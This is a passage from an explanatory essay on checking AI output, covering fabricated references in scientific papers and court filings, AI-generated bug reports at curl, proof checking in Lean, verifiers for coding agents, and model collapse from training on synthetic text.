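In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used a similar program that searches three databases and compares titles, authors and years. It took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference. In a validation sample, all 75 references the program had confirmed were real, but so were 8 of the 75 it had classed as fabricated. A match is therefore strong evidence that a paper exists, but a failed search calls for further checking.

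### Why a second checker may add little

An obvious remedy for an unreliable checker is to add another one, but like repeated passes by a single verifier, this works well only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of two checkers lets through 200 of 1,000 false claims. Together they miss only 40 if their mistakes are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same claims:

share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

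Here p is the false-acceptance rate of each checker, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r = 0, the misses are independent, and the second checker catches 160 of the 200 false claims that the first missed. If r = 0.5, it catches only 80, so each error it catches costs twice as much, and both checkers miss 12% of all the false claims, or 120. If r = 1, both checkers miss the same claims, so the second catches none of the 200.

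Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't be used directly as r in the formula, because the models were answering questions, not checking claims. But a model that would have made a mistake itself is less likely to detect it in another model's answer.

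Agreement between models can still be useful if their errors tend to differ. Naser asked ten models for references and found that works named by at least three of them were real 95.6% of the time. Models that invent a paper rarely invent the same one, so requiring agreement removes most fabricated references. Some of the remaining 4.4% may be real papers that the lookup missed. Agreement helps less with a popular misconception, because models that learned it from the same web pages will probably agree on it. A search may not help either if the first page they all find repeats it.

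The most useful second checker is therefore one that works in a different way from the first. Software and mathematics offer several.

### Checking code by running it

A programmer can check code by running tests on it. Once somebody has written a test, running it again costs almost nothing. A fluent explanation of why the code should work has no effect on the result. SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of 500 tasks from real software projects, counts a task as solved only if the relevant tests pass.

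Tests of a finished program come too late to help an AI agent choose its next step. A model can judge each proposed step instead, but this soon becomes expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost on SWE-Bench Verified with an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7. Without extra checking, the agent solved 75.47% of the tasks. When it generated three options at every step and used its own model to choose between them, the cost rose to 3.35 times the original and the success rate was slightly lower, at 75.27%. When a small separate model chose instead, the cost was 2.26 times the original and the success rate rose to 76.40%.

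Zou and colleagues then trained the small model to decide when the agent should consider alternatives. The small model scores the action that the agent proposes, and the agent goes ahead if the score is high. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks the best. The agent generated alternatives at only 3.43% of the steps, and its success rate rose to 77.20% for 1.09 times the original cost. A second agent, using a different model, improved from 72.60% to 74.27% for 1.13 times the cost.

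These gains are small, and some of the first agent's 1.73-point improvement could be luck, because its results varied by about a percentage point between runs. If the whole improvement is real, each additional solved task cost about as much as five ordinary attempts. The calculation also understates the method's cost by treating the small model as free to run, although a model of that size is cheap. The saving compared with checking every step is much clearer than the improvement in the code.

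The same experiment also shows how much a reliable verifier would help. The agent attempted every task three times, and at least one attempt succeeded for 82.20% of the tasks. When the agent's own model chose among the three attempts, it picked a correct one for only 75.85%. So for about six tasks in every hundred, the agent had produced a correct solution but its model failed to pick it.

Even a program that passes every test can fail on an input nobody thought of. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, both may contain the same mistake about what the program should do.

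### What the proof checker Lean guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest mechanical check. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a bottleneck of trust, because no mathematician can personally verify every result. One check in Lean can replace much of the work that readers would otherwise each have to repeat.

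Lean converts a proof into many elementary steps. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mistakes by the tools that help write the proof, including language models, do no harm because the kernel checks the finished proof. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with independent software, which guards against a bug in Lean itself. As an example, he mentions Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who resolved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

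The guarantee covers only the claim that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Lean can automatically list the axioms a proof uses and report any gaps the author has left open. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, dividing the whole number 1 by the whole number 2 gives 0 unless the author specifies fractions, so a formula can look right and mean something else.

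Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested how well machines can do this remaining part. One of their test sets contains 471 Lean statements about special functions, of which 289 are wrong, some deliberately. GPT-5.5, comparing each statement with the original mathematics, accepted 28 of the wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 9.7%. When it judged sixteen statements at a time, which takes fewer requests, it accepted 45.

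Mei and Douglas's own method adds several checks to the direct comparison. One model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two English versions. One program tests the formula with actual numbers where it can, and another looks for empty proofs. Together, the checks accepted 5 of the 289 wrong statements, or 1.7%. But they also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone, and every false alarm makes more work for an expert or another program. The researchers developed their method on this kind of material. On undergraduate problems from elsewhere, it accepted 6.9% of the wrong statements, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.5.

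The two mechanical checks caught errors that every language model in the comparison had missed. In one case, the original text listed the zeros of a function (the points where it equals zero) by their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead ordered them by their real part and assumed the list was complete. No such list can exist, because there are always more zeros with smaller real parts. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the proof passed Lean's kernel without establishing anything about the function. The program for finding empty proofs detected the problem by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and confirming that the proof still worked.

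In another case, the Lean version was faithful but the original was false. It asserted that a certain error bound held for a whole class of functions. For the exponential function, the bound requires a constant C such that

|z| ≤ C|z|² for every z between 0 and 1

Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no constant works. The numerical check found this counterexample. In the same collection of graduate-level problems, it flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and expert reviewers found a real defect in every one.

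This combination of methods made formalisation fairly quick. Mei and Douglas report that formalising about 1,000 entries from a standard reference work on mathematical functions took two person-months, or roughly 20 minutes of human work per entry. That time includes writing and proving the statements as well as checking them.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems, each with a formal proof in Lean, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. With a formal proof, a reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper instead of having to follow the whole argument.

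On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Lean's kernel rejects errors such as a wrong sign in the middle of a proof, but a wrong sign in the theorem's statement could survive if the altered statement were also provable.

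### Which claims have become cheap to check?

Checking a claim has become easy where a program can make an exact comparison. A program can find out in about a second whether a database contains a paper with a given title, and many software tests take little longer. No mathematician has to confirm the individual steps of a finished Lean proof. Each additional check in these cases requires mostly computing time, which can keep getting less expensive as computers improve.

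Machines can do some of the work of checking facts that a public web page can settle. A machine can check a whole article for about 18 cents, while people charge several dollars for a single claim. But even when given the right page, the models that Niwa and colleagues tested gave the wrong verdict at least a quarter of the time. They are accurate enough for deciding which claims a person should look at first, but not for replacing that person where a mistake would have serious consequences.

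Checking a claim still takes a lot of work when someone has to interpret it. A database search can expose an invented reference within seconds, but somebody has to read a real paper to see whether it supports the claim. The same difficulty arises when a Lean statement doesn't express what the mathematician meant, or when a program runs correctly but does the wrong job.

Claims with no public evidence are the hardest to check. To settle a claim about a private conversation or an experiment that nobody has run, someone has to interview the people involved or do the experiment. Cheaper language models do little to reduce that cost.

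## What happens when output exceeds the capacity to check it?

Fabricated references have reached the published scientific literature in large numbers, even though they should be among the easiest fabrications to keep out. A program can look up whether a cited paper exists.

### Counting fabricated references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

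A program took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, finding 95.1% of the titles. Many of the others were misread or belonged to sources such as news articles. The researchers used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, corrected the misread titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

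Some real works are missing from every database, so an unmatched title doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. Zhao and colleagues therefore made no judgment about individual references. The unmatched share had been roughly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they treated that level as the normal rate of ordinary errors. In simplified form, their estimate is:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

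If 10 in every 1,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 14 are unmatched now, the estimate is 4 per 1,000, although nobody can tell which 4 of the 14 they are. The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Archive | Papers examined | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
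| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives contain 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued from September to December. They consider this a lower bound because their program allows for misspellings and checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The method also works poorly for obscure journals, heavily mathematical papers, and fields that leave titles out of their references.

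The estimate could be too high because it assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old level. If authors now cite more sources that databases cover badly, those citations would look like fabrications. But the excess is larger in fields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use (the correlation is 0.44), and the same pattern appears among individual papers. A change in database coverage would not easily explain that.

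Most of the affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This makes spot checks ineffective. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

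These papers tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers, and have since increased their output almost twice as much. So the people most likely to let a fabrication through are also increasing their output fastest.

### Why another audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models described earlier, also led an audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

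The last of these increases looks steeper than it was because the 2025 figure is an average over a year in which the rate was climbing. Counted another way, there were 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Growth may have been slowing by then, though seven weeks is a short period.

The audit checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is about twenty times as high.

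Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed gives to each article it lists, which excluded 23% of all references. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit included a fabricated reference only if it carried a false identifier or another paper's. The other fabricated references were among those excluded. If 1.2% of the excluded references were fabricated, they alone would account for Zhao and colleagues' entire estimate.

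Topaz's team also used a stricter definition, counting a reference as fabricated only if its title was in none of four databases. The team found that 91% of its system's flags were correct, but according to Practical Neurology, the team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. The audit is therefore good evidence for the minimum number of fabricated references, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the total. Both studies date the sharp rise to mid-2024, and their very different methods make that date more credible.

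People also made bad references before they had chatbots. Xu and colleagues ran their reference-checking program, described in the previous section, on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. After checking the flagged references by hand, they found that 1.07% of the papers contained at least one invalid reference. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025, so the earlier average was more than half the 2025 rate. Some of these errors spread by copying. For example, sixteen papers cited the same real work, on a method called AugMix, under the same wrong title.

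*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an attempt by the journal *Nature*'s news team and a company called Grounded AI to estimate the total for all fields. They sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company's software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were fine, and the journalists could not reach a conclusion about the other 13.

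The 65 publications with an invalid reference make up about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. The true number is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked, and small publishers have less money for screening. But Xu and colleagues' data from earlier years suggest that some of the 65 would have had an invalid reference even without AI.

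### What gets past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who screen each submission before it appears. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references got through. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they catch fabrications mainly when a paper has other faults as well.

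Peer review removes few of the fabricated references in preprints. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references.

Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Grounded AI's software flags roughly ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of the fake ones. An editor who looks for fabrications can keep many out, but any in a manuscript that gets past the editor will probably stay there.

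Naser's program could check a paper with 40 references in less than a minute, so the time required does not explain why so many fabricated references survive. A better explanation is that nobody regards checking them as their job. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 91.5% thought authors were mainly responsible for correct references, but 41.5% admitted that they copied reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, so the true figures may be worse.

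Conferences can take over reference checking with a manageable amount of work. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had a company screen more than 700,000 references automatically, which left 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a fabricated reference.

Once a paper is in print, a correction usually depends on someone noticing the error. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from an automatic alert that a dental journal had published a garbled reference to one of his preprints, which listed *Nature* as the journal. He reported it in January 2026, and the dental journal corrected the reference in March. Such corrections are unusual; Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

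### Invented works in Google Scholar

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, with no link to a text. These entries are useful for old books that nobody has put online, but a fabricated reference can also create such an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no identifiable publication behind them have multiplied since 2024, and the pattern appeared in all four archives.

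Searching for a cited paper's title is the simplest check, but it becomes less reliable when authors copy fabricated citations. In the hypothetical case of "Dekker and Rowe (2017)", a student who searched for the title might find an entry in Google Scholar and conclude that the paper exists. Automated checks can fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' program accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it would count a fabrication as real once enough authors had copied it. A stricter program could require a link to the paper itself, but then people would have to check more old and obscure works by hand.

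Invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen have also entered the academic record (Maiberg, 2026, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). Models seldom invent the same paper twice, but they seem to reuse names. Repetition makes readers more likely to trust an author's name, and it makes a false claim easier for a model to learn.

### Penalties and limits at arXiv and Wikipedia

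arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). As the checked-share formula implies, if volunteers put in the same hours as before, they now have half as much time for each paper. Authors of good papers bear part of the cost too, because their work can wait for days or weeks.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles in computer science unless they had already been through peer review, on the grounds that so many were machine-written. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning. Machine-written papers did make up a larger share of reviews than of other papers. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that they contained almost six times as many machine-written ones. By that estimate, even a perfectly enforced rule would stop only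 about one machine-written paper in seven. It would also keep out reviews that people had written themselves, and could halve the number of papers in arXiv's section on computers and society.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). Examples are a fabricated reference or a leftover AI-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research Information reports that after the ban, authors must have each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before they can post it. Sigurðsson says this condition applies in some cases, typically for three papers.

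The high standard of proof protects authors from false accusations, but somebody still has to find the evidence. arXiv relies on a detection program and complaints from readers. A severe penalty deters people less if they don't expect to be caught, and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts about enforcement. Routine reference checks would make the ban more credible. Sigurðsson says that screening tools take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date, as AI tools change and users adapt. That is a serious problem for programs that try to recognise machine-written prose, but less so for looking up titles, since how well a model writes doesn't affect whether a cited paper exists.

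In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Submissions that month still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have worked. arXiv introduced it because a small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers, and it may have stopped them while other authors submitted more. The hours that moderators spend on rejected papers would be a better test. Neither of the large audits can show whether the one-year ban has reduced fabricated references, because both use data from before it began.

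Wikipedia's volunteers face a similar imbalance. Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion among several editors, while a model can write one in a minute. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete a machine-written article immediately if it was clear that no person had reviewed it. The accepted signs resemble arXiv's, such as references to works that don't exist and remarks addressed to the model's user. Removing such an article now takes much less work, but someone still has to notice the signs first. Later that year, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

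### Invented precedents in court

When a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the opposing lawyers and the judge waste time looking for it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the best-known early case, in which a Manhattan judge in 2023 penalised two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some judges now make the lawyer at fault pay part of the resulting costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a dispute in which a federal judge removed a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

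Professional penalties apply to only some of the people responsible. Hicks notes that most of the known cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. Free tools that look up a citation in court records may help them more than the threat of a fine.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that mention fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

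The database is an imperfect measure of the trend because it includes a fabrication only if someone noticed it and the court mentioned it in a decision. If judges got used to fake citations and stopped writing about them, the count would fall in the same way. In Britain, by contrast, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of confirmed and suspected cases rose from 76 in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 in late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These numbers are small, though, and some of the increase could come from finding older cases.

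### Bug reports and code review at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. For years the project paid people who reported security flaws. This worked well while finding a flaw, or even writing a convincing report of one, took real effort. With a language model, anyone could produce a detailed report in minutes and send it in on the chance of a reward.

The maintainers of curl, many of them volunteers, had to investigate each vulnerability report. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, shows a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the evidence for it were all invented. He estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian-language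 news article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The maintainers stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have been "practically gone" since that spring. Removing the reward probably helped, but models were improving at the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

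The maintainers' workload did not fall, because accurate reports started arriving in large numbers. They accepted no security reports in July. During one stretch in October they received about ten a day, and Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that people would have to report all but the more serious flaws publicly. This lets outsiders help assess the reports, but attackers might read them too. Stenberg expects that risk to be limited to minor flaws, since the maintainers could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below "high" severity.

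In November, an Anthropic service that scans free software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Each report claimed at least that the code had a defect, which was true 91% of the time, and that the defect was a security risk, which was true 11% of the time. The second figure was lower partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The first claim is often easy to test, since many reports come with code that triggers the problem, but judging the second requires an understanding of how people use curl.

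Stenberg's slides quote a more extreme example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The average ratio was 12 for the false news articles in *VEX-Bench*, which a machine checked. Contrast Security sells security software and has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, but the arithmetic is sound if every finding needs half an hour. A company could save most of the review cost by checking the serious findings first.

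Code review has the same problem. Developers propose changes to curl as "pull requests", which a maintainer reads before accepting. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026), an email to followers of the project, describes a steep rise in pull requests written partly by AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the code they are submitting. Automated tests can catch some mistakes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the change is a good idea, which is hard to discuss with someone who can't explain the code.

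curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This is a better design than a monthly limit like arXiv's. Contributors can submit something new only after a maintainer has dealt with something old, so the flow of new work from each person slows down automatically when reviewers fall behind. It does less against a flood of new contributors who send in one or two changes each.

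### Worse models or more use?

A rise in published fabrications does not mean that models are getting worse. For references, the number depends on three things:

published fabrications = references taken from models × fabrication rate × share that nobody catches

Suppose authors take one million references from models in one year, and 20% are fabricated. The next year the rate falls to 10%, but authors take four million. The number of fabricated references doubles from 200,000 to 400,000, and if people catch the same share each year, the number in print doubles too.

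Greater use of models is the likelier explanation for the rise in fabricated references in science. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, when models were improving but also spreading quickly, and fields that use them more have more fabricated references. Growth in the number of papers cannot fully explain the rise, because fabrications also increased as a share of all references. Authors must be taking a larger share of their references from models, or checking them less.

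Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants may be responsible for invented references, since they can assemble a reference list automatically. But the librarian Aaron Tay points out that tools made for academic work almost never invented a paper in a test of 100 references or in earlier studies, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each reference. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. General chatbots are a more likely source of invented titles, and authors could avoid most of these by switching to a specialised tool.

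The court figures suggest that better tools can eventually outweigh heavier use. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 used AI in their work, up from 80% a year earlier. But new cases in Charlotin's database fell by 19% over the first three quarters of 2026. Something similar may have happened in science since the two large audits ended, in August 2025 and February 2026.

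Fewer fabrications don't necessarily mean less checking, however. When curl's maintainers stopped accepting security reports in July, fabricated reports had already been rare for months.

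## How do errors compound when models learn only from earlier models?

In the worst case, called replacement, each model generation learns only from text that the previous one wrote. Replacement shows most clearly how errors build up when nothing corrects them, but it is not a forecast, because developers have no reason to throw away all their human text.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error. The main one is finite samples. A model that learns from a limited amount of text misses whatever that text happens to leave out. The second is limited capacity. If a single bell curve is fitted to two separate groups, it may peak in the gap between them, where there was hardly any data. On its own, this error doesn't compound, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly. The third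 is imperfect training, which can produce a model worse than the best its design allows, even with unlimited data.

### A bell curve fitted to its own output

Finite samples alone will eventually ruin a model. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation σ of 10 cm. A researcher measures n = 100 people, calculates the mean and variance, and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 new heights from the fitted distribution, fits another distribution to those, and repeats.

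The mean of each sample misses the mean of its curve by a random amount with variance σ²/n, so the first error is typically about 1 cm. Nothing pulls later estimates back towards 170, because each new sample comes from the latest curve and not from real people. The errors therefore add up:

variance of the estimated mean after t rounds ≈ tσ²/n

After 10 rounds, the typical error is about 3 cm. The approximation works while the spread is still near its starting value, but the spread is shrinking too. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the variance of the curve that produced the sample, so:

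expected variance after t rounds = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds, so the last curve describes a population whose heights are too similar. The average height moves in smaller steps as the spread shrinks, but those steps still add up to a typical error of about 8 cm by then.

Multiplying each variance estimate by n/(n − 1) removes the bias, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in any individual run still shrinks towards zero, even though the expected variance stays constant. This happens because the changes multiply. A variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of where it started. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up, while a typical run with n = 100 falls to about 36% of its starting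 variance after 100 rounds. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no estimation method can fundamentally improve on this rate of loss without outside information.

However, the process is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value, far more rounds than there will be model generations. Random sampling error is therefore a negligible threat to anything well represented in a large training set.

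Biased sampling reduces variance much faster. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that the usual procedures for choosing a model's words favour likely ones, so even a perfect model's output would over-represent common content. If that bias removes 10% of the variance in each round, about 35% is left after ten rounds, however large the samples are.

### Why rare content disappears first

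Random sampling is more dangerous for text than for average heights, because much of what a text contains appears only a few times. Suppose an item makes up a share π of all tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The probability that it is missing from a sample of n tokens is:

(1 − π)^n ≈ e^(−πn)

In a sample of 30,000 tokens, a word that makes up one token in 1,000 is practically certain to appear. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 is missing about 5% of the time, and one with a frequency of one in 30,000 is missing 37% of the time. A model that learns only by counting words gives a missing word a probability of zero, so no later model can recover it.

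A word that survives one round can still disappear in the next. A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives its approximate chance of surviving repeated rounds:

| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. The same reasoning applies loosely to facts. Thousands of pages give the capital of France, but perhaps only one gives the date of a village fire, so the date is likely to be lost sooner.

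Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this on a simple program that predicts each word from the two before it. The first version learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version learned from 30,000 tokens written by its predecessor. After twelve generations, about four fifths of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) were gone. Le could predict the loss at every step to within three percentage points from word frequencies alone, without fitting anything to the results. Sampling explains almost all the loss in a model this simple.

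### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a neural language model. They took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this artificial data, used it to generate another data set in the same way, and repeated the process. They ran the experiment five times and published sample outputs up to the ninth generation of models.

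They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text that they had kept out of the training data:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Training OPT-125m on the real Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues describe the later loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. Either way, the models trained on synthetic text still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m did before this training. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

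The sample outputs look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model, which had trained on real articles, wrote a muddled paragraph about architecture that dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth model generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Since the first model also made errors, not every error in the later texts is a result of collapse.

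The models generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which probably made their output narrower. But every block of synthetic text followed a prompt from the original articles, so human text kept influencing the loop.

Le repeated the experiment without either feature, letting OPT-125m write from an empty prompt and choose words at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten model generations, so the damage does not depend on the search method. The training text kept 59% of its original rare words, compared with the 33% that word frequencies predicted, probably because every model started from Meta's pretrained version, which had learned many rare words from human text. When Le trained a much smaller neural network from scratch each time, only 4% of the rare words were left after six model generations, partly because the network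 misspelled most of them from the start.

Even the best-known experiments on replacement test a milder case than the theory describes, because a pretrained model brings human knowledge back into every round. They also use very small models. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence as fragmented, since researchers measure collapse in different ways and lack standard tools. These numbers therefore can't be used to estimate a rate of decline for current models.

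### Fluent text with wrong answers

Perplexity mainly measures how well a model predicts ordinary wording. In "The treaty was signed in 1648", grammar and common usage make most words easy to guess, and only the date requires knowledge of the treaty. A model could get many dates wrong without much effect on its average score.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, therefore tested factual accuracy separately. They repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic. After each round they gave it 100 questions on each of five subjects, including geography, world religions and US history.

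One study divides the decline into three stages. The model first answers correctly, then gives wrong answers in the right format, often with high confidence, and finally stops giving sensible answers. The second stage was mainly visible when the training data still included some human text. With only synthetic text, the model moved through that stage quickly and began to write gibberish.

The correct answer to one history question was that the Spanish wanted to expand their territory in America. With 25% synthetic text, the model initially gave this answer a probability of 0.999. By the sixth generation, it answered "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936. With 100% synthetic text, the fourth generation replied with fragments such as "a brutal and brutal spectacle".

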